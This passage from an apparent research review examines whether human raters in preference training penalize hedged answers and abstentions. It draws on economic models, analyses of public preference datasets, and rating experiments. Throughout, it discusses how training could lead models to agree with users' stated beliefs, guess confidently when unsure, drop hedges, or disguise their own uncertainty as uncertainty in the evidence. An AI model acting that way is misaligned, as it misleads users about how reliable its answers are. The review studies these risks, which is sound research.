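3. Hard work brings the employee's estimate closer to the truth, and so on average closer to the boss's estimate. The boss can therefore encourage work by paying more when the two estimates are close.
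4. An employee who can find out what the boss thinks earns more by reporting something closer to it.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the distortion. A boss wants to know how many weeks a project will take. The employee's evidence points to 20 weeks, but a remark in the corridor suggests that the boss expects 12. Suppose that the evidence, the boss's estimate and the remark each add an independent error of the same typical size, and that there is no other information.

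The employee's evidence differs from the truth by one error, while the hint differs by two, the boss's and its own. An honest estimate therefore gives the evidence twice the weight of the hint, which comes to 17.3 weeks. The report that best matches the boss's opinion reverses those weights and comes to 14.7 weeks, because the hint differs from that opinion by one error and the evidence by two. The boss can't work out the employee's evidence from the report without knowing exactly what the employee overheard.

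Because of the distortion, the boss learns least when the employee knows least. If the variance of the error in the employee's evidence were nine times as large, the employee would earn the most by reporting 12.7 weeks. The boss would hear near-perfect agreement from someone with almost nothing to add, and that person would have no financial reason to mention how weak the evidence is.

Prendergast finds that a firm may do best by dropping incentive pay altogether. Employees then have no reason to distort their reports, but they also lose a reason to work hard. Employees' wish to conform can also lead firms to centralize decisions more.

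Hanson objects that a boss in this model should hide their opinion until the employee has reported, yet real bosses with yes-men usually make their views known. He suggests that these bosses want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. The objection has less force for language models, because users often reveal their opinion just by asking. Someone who writes "The treaty was signed in 1648, wasn't it?" has shown what they believe, and a rater who shares that belief and can't check it has nothing better to compare the answer with.

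An employee may also defy an instruction in order to seem talented. Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* describes how this can happen when only the employee knows how accurate their information is, because someone with poor information would have more reason to comply. A model might likewise impress a rater by contradicting them, so theory alone isn't enough to predict whether ratings will favor agreement or disagreement.

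### Why experts guess at questions nobody can answer

Prendergast's problem would largely go away if the boss eventually learned the true value and could pay more for answers closer to it. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) shows that checking answers against the truth doesn't solve the related problem of getting experts to admit they have no answer.

In their model, a decision-maker asks an expert a question with two possible answers. The expert may be competent or incompetent, and the question may be answerable or unanswerable. The 2018 working-paper version gives the examples of predicting a close election and recommending a price from data that don't reveal demand. A competent expert learns either the answer or that the question is unanswerable. An incompetent expert learns neither. The expert replies, and the decision-maker acts on the reply and then judges how likely the expert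 is to be competent. In the simplest version, the expert cares only about that judgment.

In an example with invented numbers, there are 80 consultations, half of the experts are competent, a quarter of the questions are answerable, and both answers are equally likely.

| | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Competent expert | 10 (knows the answer) | 30 (knows that nobody can answer) |
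| Incompetent expert | 10 (knows neither) | 30 (knows neither) |

Suppose at first that everyone is honest. Ten experts give the right answer and 70 say "I don't know". Of those 70, 30 are competent, so the decision-maker gives an expert who admits ignorance a 43% chance (30/70) of being competent, compared with 100% for an expert who gives the right answer.

If the decision-maker now checks every answer and treats anyone who gets it wrong as certainly incompetent, an expert who doesn't know does better by guessing. A coin toss is right half the time, which gives the expert a reputation of 100%, and wrong half the time, which gives 0, for an average of 50%. Admitting ignorance gives only 43%, so experts who don't know stop admitting it. Once they all guess, 45 of the 80 answers are right on average, and the decision-maker can't distinguish the 10 experts who knew from the 35 who were lucky.

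Backus and Little argue that the decision-maker can't credibly threaten such a harsh response to errors, even with numbers that would make it seem to work. If 80% of experts were competent, for example, "I don't know" would leave an expert at 75%, which is better than the coin toss. But a competent expert with an unanswerable question knows no more about the answer than an incompetent one and has as much to gain by guessing, so a wrong guess is no better evidence of incompetence than "I don't know". Experts who can't answer therefore do better to guess, because a right guess improves their reputation and the decision-maker can't credibly judge a wrong one more harshly than an admission.

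The incentives change if the decision-maker later learns whether the question was answerable. In the earlier example of 80 consultations with honest experts, everyone says "I don't know" to the 60 unanswerable questions. Half of these experts are competent, so the decision-maker still gives someone who admits ignorance a 50% chance of being competent. The decision-maker can reasonably lower that chance to 0 for anyone who answers, because a competent expert would have known the question was unanswerable, so a competent expert admits ignorance.

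An incompetent expert also does better by admitting ignorance than by bluffing, without knowing which questions a competent expert could answer. Saying "I don't know" earns 50% on the three questions out of four that a competent expert couldn't answer either, and 0 on the fourth, for an average of 37.5%. Bluffing earns 0 on those three and 100% on the fourth, for an average of 25%.

The remedy is weaker when more questions are answerable. If half of the experts are competent, some of the incompetent ones start to bluff once more than a third of the questions are answerable, though competent experts still admit when a question is unanswerable. The decision-maker also has to know enough to recognize an unanswerable question. Backus and Little suggest that organizations facing hard questions may do better to have experts manage other experts than to judge experts by outcomes alone.

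Training can put similar pressure on a model if raters give higher scores to replies that seem competent. The remedy is easy to apply to a question about a novel that doesn't exist, because raters who are told that the novel isn't real can mark down any model that supplies a plot. It is harder to apply to a question about the MD5 hash of "gremlin", which anyone with the right tool can compute. A rater who checked only whether the question had an answer would take "I'm not sure" as a sign of incompetence, even from a model without that tool.

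Prendergast's boss and Backus and Little's decision-maker both want accurate information, and neither model depends on threat or disloyalty, which helped to explain how managers reacted to employees who challenged them. The trouble is that the boss can't observe the true value or the employee's effort, and the decision-maker can't observe the expert's competence or the question's difficulty. The two comparisons therefore predict different results for raters. If raters penalize doubt because it feels like a challenge, reassuring them about the AI model's intentions should shrink the penalty. That should do little if the reason is that they can't tell a well-founded "I don't know" from an incompetent one, and telling them what the AI model could have known should then help much more.

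## What preference datasets show about hedged answers and non-answers

Several large preference datasets are public, so researchers can check whether raters penalized uncertainty. Raters' choices are more direct evidence than experiments on financial advisers and witnesses, because reward models train on choices like these. But the people who collected the data weren't testing for this penalty, and the two answers in a pair usually differ in much more than how sure they sound.

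### Counting words of doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public datasets for expressions of doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe") and certainty ("I'm 100% certain"). One contains answers written with the help of a web browser, another contains summaries, and a third, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, contains replies that crowd workers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The fourth is synthetic, so humans may not have made all of its choices.

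Words of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Every pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so raters chose texts with words of doubt about 47% of the time. When raters compared a hedged text with a plain one, they chose the hedged one 9% less often.

Words of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with words of certainty. This agrees with the experiments in which people trusted "I'm certain" less than a plain statement.

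Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt rather than toward certainty. The best evidence is the direct comparison, in which raters chose text expressing doubt 8% less often than text expressing certainty. Compared with plain text, the two did equally badly.

These percentages don't fit together well. If each kind of wording had a fixed score, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, certainty would lose to plain text by 9% and doubt would lose to certainty by 8%. Doubt should then lose to plain text by about 17%, not 9%. The three comparisons use different pairs, which probably differ in other ways, such as the kind of question. None of the figures cleanly estimates how much a hedge reduces raters' preference for an answer.

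Even a penalty this small could matter in training. Suppose "9% less often" means that plain texts won 54.5% of the time and hedged ones 45.5%. By the earlier calculation, with β again at 0.1, a model that hedged half of its answers before training would hedge about 14% of them afterward. Zhou and colleagues found that a reward model trained on these datasets penalized expressions of doubt.

### Finding differences without a word list

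A search for phrases like "I think" counts "I think it was 1987" and "I think you'll love it" alike, and it misses doubt expressed in other words. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a method that doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for.

The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct this difference from 32 features, with about four active for a typical pair. A language model read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described what distinguished the two answers. A second model checked the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped features whose descriptions failed.

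The last step used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant. A change of −14 percentage points means roughly that the answer with the feature won 43% of the time and the other answer won 57%.

Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets. The features most relevant to doubt and non-answers in six of them are:

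| Dataset | What one answer did | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Expressed uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserted definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| LMArena | Used cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 | 22% |
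| LMArena | Refused the request | −31 | 16% |
| Reddit | Gave a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gave a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Used tentative language instead of assertive statements | +3 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Made its advice depend on the user's circumstances | +1 | 12% |

Replies that offered doubt instead of an answer tended to lose. But the feature with the clearest result, in HH-RLHF, combines expressing uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott") with deflecting ("What makes you ask?"). Raters could dislike only the deflection and still produce the 14-point drop.

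PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, has one feature that combines hedging with refusing and another for tentative language alone. Answers that avoided both hedging and refusing gained 9 points. Tentative language alone gained 3 points, which is probably noise, since ten of the dataset's 16 features had larger effects and only seven effects were statistically significant. Raters in this dataset seem to have minded a missing answer more than cautious wording.

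The PRISM results are also evidence against a general dislike of doubt. PRISM's organizers encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion with 21 models. Participants marked down uncertainty that replaced an answer, but they also marked down definitive opinions, and they disliked it even more when a model wouldn't express any opinion on a controversial topic (−14 points). They seem to have wanted a substantive reply that didn't take sides. The effects may look larger than they would in ordinary pairs, because Movva and colleagues compared only the best and worst of the four answers a participant ranked.

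In the Community Alignment dataset, advice that depended on circumstances did about as well as a definite recommendation. Asked to compare replies about how well a job applicant needs to know a language, one rater preferred the reply that gave an intermediate level for most positions and an advanced level for senior or research roles. The rater complained that a competing reply was "too strict." The qualification was useful because it showed how the level needed varies between jobs.

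The regressions control for length but not for the other features, so the 21-point loss for cautious framing in LMArena may partly reflect refusals that use the same cautious language. In HH-RLHF, predicting choices from all the features together achieved only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% in LMArena. The 14-point penalty in HH-RLHF therefore comes from a set of features that leaves out most of what predicts choices there.

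### Hedging, abstaining and refusing on policy grounds

The largest effect in the table, the 31-point loss for refusals in LMArena, is weak evidence of how raters treat "I don't know". LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors compare two models' replies to their own prompts. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest, they found models correctly refusing toxic requests on policy grounds, while the other model often complied.

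*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) separates policy refusals from admissions of inability in 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from the same website. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand to train a classifier, which then sorted all the replies. It was right 88% of the time on labeled replies it hadn't seen. One category covers replies that decline because the model lacks the ability or information, which is close to abstention. Another covers replies that mention such a limit but still attempt the task, which is close to a hedged answer.

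| Type of reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Hedged for lack of ability or information | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Declined for lack of ability or information | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Policy refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Better models might hedge less and also write better answers, which would make raters seem to penalize hedging more than they do. Pasch therefore controlled for which models were competing, the length of both replies and how closely each matched the prompt. Hedged answers still had a win rate about 10 points lower than normal ones, abstentions 21 points lower and policy refusals 37 points lower.

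Hedged answers lost about half as much as abstentions, which is what we would expect if raters care about what a reply contains as well as its manner, since a hedged answer gives the user something to work with. Better wording seems to recover only a little of the loss from abstaining. Among abstentions, being one standard deviation more similar to the prompt was associated with a win rate 2.5 points higher. Similarity is a rough measure of whether the reply addressed the user's request. Longer abstentions didn't do significantly better than short ones, but length is a poor measure of helpfulness, and Pasch didn't test whether an abstention does better when it tells the user where to find the answer.

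Pasch suggests that policy refusals do worst because users take them as a judgment of their intentions but accept a lack of real-time data as an ordinary limit. That would fit the idea that threat makes a penalty larger. Another, simpler explanation is that when one model refuses on policy grounds, the competing model can often supply what the user asked for, but when one model lacks information, the other may lack it too.

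But users of one website aren't typical of all raters. In HH-RLHF, replies that engaged with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lost 14 points, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, one feature for fulfilling harmful requests was associated with a loss of 34 points. Whether raters prefer a policy refusal can therefore depend on the dataset. A figure that combines policy refusals with abstentions could be positive or negative depending on the raters, even if every group disliked "I don't know" equally.

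*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) is weak evidence against a penalty for refusals. It reports almost identical refusal rates in chosen and rejected responses, around 72–73%. Those rates are hard to believe for ordinary replies, since Pasch's classifier found about 6% in Chatbot Arena, counting abstentions and policy refusals together. The paper's detector probably flags many replies that aren't refusals, which would hide a real difference.

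### Did the hedged answers deserve to lose?

To measure an uncertainty penalty, a study has to hold correctness fixed, and most of these analyses don't. Movva and colleagues went further and tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, though they kept doubtful cases. (The paper's appendix describes the filter as removing subjective material, but travel tips and discussions of abortion stayed in, which fits the main text.)

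*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the same method to 27,734 pairs and removed the same kind of question. It explains that raters would mostly choose between answers to such questions by correctness, which the method is unlikely to detect. The reason is sensible, but it means the most systematic analyses leave out many of the questions for which "I don't know" is either right or wrong, such as what the MD5 hash of "gremlin" is.

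Pasch kept factual questions but didn't check the answers. In one of the paper's examples of an abstention, a model asked for the current price of gold says it has no access to real-time data. That response should lose to a model that looked up the price but beat one that made a price up. Pasch counts a loss to either model the same way.

Some of the observed penalty could be fair, because hedged answers may be wrong more often. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues gave nine language models multiple-choice exam questions, mostly with instructions to express how sure they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt.

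A rater who ignored hedging and always recognized a right answer would pick it over a wrong one, and would toss a coin if both were right or both were wrong. The gap between how often this rater picked certain and doubtful answers would equal the difference in their accuracy, which is 21 points here. The certain answer would win 60.5% of the time and the doubtful one 39.5%.

That accuracy gap is more than twice as large as the gap Zhou and colleagues found in real choices. It may be smaller when both answers address the same question, because models might hedge more on hard questions. But an accuracy gap of about 9 points between hedged and plain answers would be enough for perfectly fair raters to produce a 9-point gap in choices. Raters who never checked anything and simply disliked hedges could produce the same gap in choices.

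An older study came closer to separating the two. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features. These included which answer was more truthful and which was more authoritative, meaning confident or forceful, perhaps at the expense of nuance. They then used a regression to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant.

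No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, as Prendergast's model of yes-men would suggest, though being authoritative was an even stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

This is the best evidence in the public datasets that raters favor a confident manner apart from accuracy, but it has two weaknesses. GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, and its judgments may have been biased toward a confident tone or missed errors that raters noticed. Also, a "less authoritative" answer isn't necessarily hedged, because it can be plain and modest without expressing any doubt.

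Sharma and colleagues' model predicted 71.3% of the choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. The features that Movva and colleagues found did much worse than a reward model on HH-RLHF. The two results use different measures, but one possible reason for the contrast is that GPT-4 could judge qualities such as truth and logic, which are hard to find in the difference between two embeddings. If so, an analysis without those qualities might conclude that raters rejected an answer for expressing doubt when they rejected it for being weaker.

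One LMArena feature compares replies that claim to be able to make or provide images with replies that say they can't. Replies claiming the ability had a win rate 3 points lower. This difference, too, is probably noise, because half of the 22 LMArena features had larger effects and only seven were significant. Still, users didn't favor the claim, which they could easily check by seeing whether an image arrived. The witness experiments suggest that confidence loses its appeal once people can see that it was unjustified.

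### Who was choosing, and when

Treating these datasets as repeated measurements of the same raters is also misleading. The Reddit data consist of votes on comments written by people. Movva and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. The 8-point gain for definitive answers suggests that the preference for unqualified advice isn't specific to AI, but forum voters aren't following a developer's instructions.

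The instructions given to raters could make a large difference to how they judge an "I don't know". *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how the Community Alignment dataset was made. In that study, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked replies and were told to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences. Raters following that instruction don't have to check claims or reward a well-judged "I don't know". If they rank an abstention low, we can infer that they found it less appealing, but not that they thought it was wrong to abstain.

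A dataset also can't reveal much about how raters treat doubt if both replies usually sound equally sure, however many choices it contains. The replies in Community Alignment came from a single model asked for four replies with diverse values, so Movva and colleagues found that they differed mainly in content and values. PRISM drew on many models and had far more variation in whether a model answered at all. Even in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched, only about one text in twenty had any words of doubt.

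Wedgwood and colleagues combined Community Alignment, PRISM and LMArena data and found that people slightly preferred replies that emphasized flexibility or embraced uncertainty to replies about concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes. Three AI judges had the opposite preference. But embracing uncertainty is advice about how to live, and a model can give it with complete confidence. People who dislike a model that has no answer for them therefore do not necessarily dislike uncertainty as a subject.

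Much of this evidence is also old. The studies by Sharma and Zhou date from 2023 and 2024, and HH-RLHF, which supplied some of the clearest results, dates from 2022, when models gave worse answers and hedged differently. The analyses from 2025 and 2026 use newer methods but still depend on public data. The leading developers keep most of their preference data private, so outsiders can't check whether those developers' current raters make the same choices.

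## What rating experiments show about confident and uncertain answers

In preference datasets, hedged answers often differ from unhedged ones in accuracy and usefulness as well as tone. Researchers can isolate the effect of tone by changing how confident an answer sounds and asking people to rate it, check it or act on it. Their experiments suggest that raters favor confident answers partly because they miss the errors in them, which can happen even if raters don't mind doubt.

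### Raters notice refusals more easily than errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models. One group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake, repetition or refusing a reasonable request. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

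The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing lowered it the most, and factual errors far less. This doesn't prove that raters care little about truth, because they couldn't mark a text down for errors they didn't notice.

On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the crowdworkers reached 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, which suggests that they missed many of the errors. A refusal like "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" is easy to recognize, but finding a wrong date usually means looking it up. The refusal category combined abstentions with overcautious policy refusals, so the experiment can't show how much "I don't know" lowers ratings by itself.

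In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction about tone. One version told them to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told them to be cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic. Such instructions could also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers checked a subset of the texts themselves. Leaving out refusals, they and the crowdworkers found these rates of factual error:

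| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only £0.60 for each pair of texts, which may have been too little to cover much checking.

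The last column is only a rough estimate of how many errors the crowdworkers caught. Some of the crowdworkers' marks may have been false alarms, and the researchers checked only about 60 texts for each instruction, so each of the researchers' rates is based on only a few errors. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. Still, the gap between 9% and 57% is large.

People also rated assertive texts as better. One group's ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with another group's overall scores, but that isn't an uncertainty penalty, because the instructions given to the models changed more than tone. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater would be right to score that reply lower. The cautious instruction also raised the share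 of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

Another result suggests that a bad impression of one quality can affect how raters judge others. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the text irrelevant but didn't affect its factual accuracy. Crowdworkers still marked such texts as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. If a hedge also gives a poor first impression, raters might see errors that aren't there, which would help explain why they marked more errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

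Hosking and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Meta had trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Command had learned from preference scores without that step. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the training method was responsible.

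### Giving raters the right answer

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a small experiment using AI systems' answers to 100 factual questions. The researchers prepared a plain version of each answer, one with words of certainty and one with words of doubt. A hedged answer might begin "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then name an actor. Nine people judged the answers, three for each version. The raters could see the correct answer and only had to decide whether the AI's answer matched it.

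Their judgments were right 87.3% of the time for plain answers, 87.3% for answers with words of certainty and 87.0% for hedged ones. With 300 judgments of each version, the difference amounts to a single judgment. (Most of the AI judges that the researchers tested on the same kind of material did mark hedged answers down.)

This result is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' findings. Their crowdworkers had to search for errors, and a confident tone may have made searching seem unnecessary. A rater who can compare an actor's name with the right one has no reason to use tone as a clue. People who judged witnesses also relied less on confidence once they had seen a confident witness make a mistake.

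But the experiment is weaker evidence that people don't mind hedging. Raters only answered a yes-or-no question about correctness, and they could mark a hedged answer as correct and still prefer the plain one. Every reply also contained an answer, so the raters never judged an abstention. And with so few raters, chance could hide a penalty of a few percentage points.

### How missed errors reward guessing

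Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each of 100 hard questions correctly, and its raters catch 30% of its errors. If it guesses every time, it gets 40 right and 60 wrong. The raters catch 18 of the wrong answers and miss 42, so 82 of its guesses look right to them.

Suppose also that the raters score replies as in the earlier example with a 75% threshold, giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for an error. Based on the errors they notice, they give guessing an average score of 0.82 − 0.18 × 3 = 0.28, which beats the 0 for abstaining. The true average is 0.40 − 0.60 × 3 = −1.4. These raters don't penalize "I don't know", and they heavily penalize every error they find, but their ratings still favor guessing.

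More generally, if a model has probability p of being right and raters catch a share d of its errors, its guesses look right with probability 1 − d(1 − p). This exceeds a threshold t when

p > 1 − (1 − t)/d

If raters catch 30% of errors (d) and the intended confidence threshold is 75% (t), guessing earns a higher average rating than abstaining whenever the model has more than a 17% chance of being right. If raters catch fewer than 25% of errors, guessing always earns more, even when the model has no chance of being right. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers caught 21% of errors in ordinary texts and 9% in assertive ones, so guessing would always earn more at those rates. They caught 57% in cautious texts, and at that rate the model would need about a 56% chance of being right, which is much closer to the intended 75%.

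These figures are illustrative, because the study didn't measure how many errors raters catch on hard factual questions. But they show that guessing and sounding confident can reinforce each other. If raters catch fewer errors in assertive text, a model that learns to guess can raise its ratings further by guessing assertively. Harsher penalties could compensate in principle, but raters who catch 30% of errors would have to score each error they caught at about −12 instead of −3 to restore the 75% threshold.

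### When people see wrong answers and abstentions

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared people's reactions to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions from an AI system. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions each, with the system's replies. For most participants, two or four of the 18 replies said "I'm unable to answer that question", either alone or with a reason. The researchers rotated the replies so that different people saw different kinds of reply to the same question.

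Nahar and colleagues report that people rating their satisfaction from 1 to 5 were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with wrong answers, and least satisfied with abstentions. The reported differences put a typical right answer about 2.3 points above an abstention and a typical wrong answer about 1.6 points above one. If a reward model copied these ratings, the threshold for answering would be far below zero, so a language model that maximized reward would never abstain.

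Participants also rated the accuracy of each answer, and rated wrong answers lower than right ones. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people's satisfaction with wrong answers can't come only from mistaking them for right ones. They are right, but the difference was only about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The overall average was 3.5, so a typical wrong answer got roughly 3.1. Participants seem to have doubted many wrong answers without recognizing them as false.

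The experiment shows that people left to judge accuracy by themselves may be more satisfied with a false answer than with an abstention. It doesn't show that they would choose an answer they knew to be wrong over "I don't know", because an answer they only doubt can be worth having when the stakes are low.

Nahar and colleagues also tested whether the dissatisfaction came from a general dislike of open questions. They measured participants' "need for cognitive closure", a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. If that dislike were the cause, participants with a high need for closure should have shown a larger gap between their satisfaction with answers and with abstentions, but their gap was almost the same as everyone else's. These participants were also worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

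Explaining an abstention raised its score when abstentions were rare. "I'm unable to answer that question" scored 1.23 by itself and 1.91 when the system added that it couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. When four of the 18 replies were abstentions, the difference was smaller (1.24 versus 1.41) and not statistically significant. This partly supports the prediction that raters penalize doubt less when a model explains it. However, even the explained abstentions scored well below wrong answers, and none of them told the user where else to look.

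At the end, participants rated the whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. On average, these ratings were about the same whether or not the system had abstained. The participants disliked the abstentions but didn't think less of the system, unlike managers who rated employees lower for raising problems. But preference data usually record judgments of individual replies, so training would reflect the dislike of abstentions and not the more favorable view of the system.

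Abstaining didn't make participants trust the system more, either. They thought its other answers were no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. Perhaps they would have trusted it more if they had known which of its answers were right, but they didn't have that information.

### What raters believe about the model

In the example with 100 hard questions, careful raters could allow for the errors they miss. Of the 82 guesses that look right, only 40 (49%) are right. Raters who knew this would prefer an abstention to any of the guesses, since 49% is well below their 75% threshold. But they would need to know how often the model is right on such questions, and they can't learn that from one answer.

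Raters would have to rely on a belief about the model's ability. With the same 30% chance of spotting an error, a rater should accept an answer that looks right only if they believe the model gets more than about 68% of such questions right. Two raters who consider errors equally bad and check equally well can therefore make opposite choices because one believes the model is more accurate.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested whether such beliefs influence choices, though with self-driving cars instead of language models. One group of participants first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that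 would be dangerous if the car did it imperfectly, and the other showed slower, safer driving.

Participants who saw the crash chose the safer driving more often than those who saw the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who watched no video. The analysis covered 46 people in each group and included only choices they said they were extremely confident about, so the result needs repeating.

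Dandekar and colleagues explain the result with a variation on the usual formula for raters' choices, in which the rater considers both what a clip shows and what the car is likely to do afterward. For example, a road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. A rater who wrongly assumes the car drives perfectly will choose the cliff road, and the car trained on that choice may go over the edge.

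They also simulated the problem on a small grid with cliffs, where they set both the agent's clumsiness and the simulated rater's belief about it. In three of the four settings, training worked best when the belief was accurate. An agent with flawless control scored 7.92 on average when the rater knew this and 3.49 when the rater assumed it was a little clumsy. A very clumsy agent averaged −7.36 with an accurate rater and −8.45 with one who assumed flawless control.

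Similarly, a rater who overestimates a language model may accept its wrong guesses and treat "I don't know" as a failure to supply something it should know. A rater who underestimates the model may reward it for abstaining on questions it could have answered. In both cases, telling raters what the model could have known should improve their choices, as the theory of experts who admit ignorance also suggests. But the driving experiment didn't test this for written answers. It gave participants an impression of the car but didn't measure whether their choices became more accurate.

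### First-person and impersonal doubt

Few experiments compare different ways of wording the same uncertain answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", while in another, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

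| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the correct answer themselves | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people more accurate, mainly because they followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also made them less willing to use the system. The answers were otherwise identical, so people weren't reacting to a difference in quality. If raters judged these systems by how much they wanted to use them, they would give a lower rating to the one that made them most accurate. None of the differences between impersonal hedges and no hedges was statistically significant.

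Participants noticed the impersonal hedges, agreeing with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. In the first-person group, the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Impersonal wording seems to have made people doubt the answer without putting them off the system. This fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people give lower ratings to advisers who doubt themselves, but not to those who describe an event as uncertain.

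Kim and colleagues measured how much people wanted to use a system after eight questions, not which of two answers they preferred. A rater comparing "I'm not sure, but" with "It's unclear, but" might prefer the impersonal version, or might dislike both equally next to a plain answer. Impersonal wording can also mislead. "It's unclear" suggests that the evidence is uncertain, which would be false if doctors know the answer and only the model is uncertain. If raters rewarded that wording, they could train a model to present its own uncertainty as uncertainty in the evidence.

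### Learning what a hedge is worth

Zhou and colleagues studied how people respond to hedges, with and without feedback. In the version without feedback, 25 people saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They had to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of the replies that began confidently and chose to look up the answer for about 90% of those that began with doubt.

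They also relied on plain replies nearly 90% of the time. People take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, so a model can seem sure without saying "I'm certain." If training teaches a model to drop its hedges, readers will treat its guesses much like its reliable answers.

Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored 0. For one group, the AI used confident wording only for right answers and hedged wording only for wrong ones. After about 20 rounds, these players relied on confident answers 99% of the time and on hedged answers about 1% of the time.

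In another group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. The players made good decisions in 76% of the rounds affected by the AI's poor calibration and in only 86% of the later rounds, when its words matched its accuracy again. A third group saw five right answers with needless hedges early on. These players did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered more fully than those who had seen the overconfident answers, reaching 98% in the later rounds.

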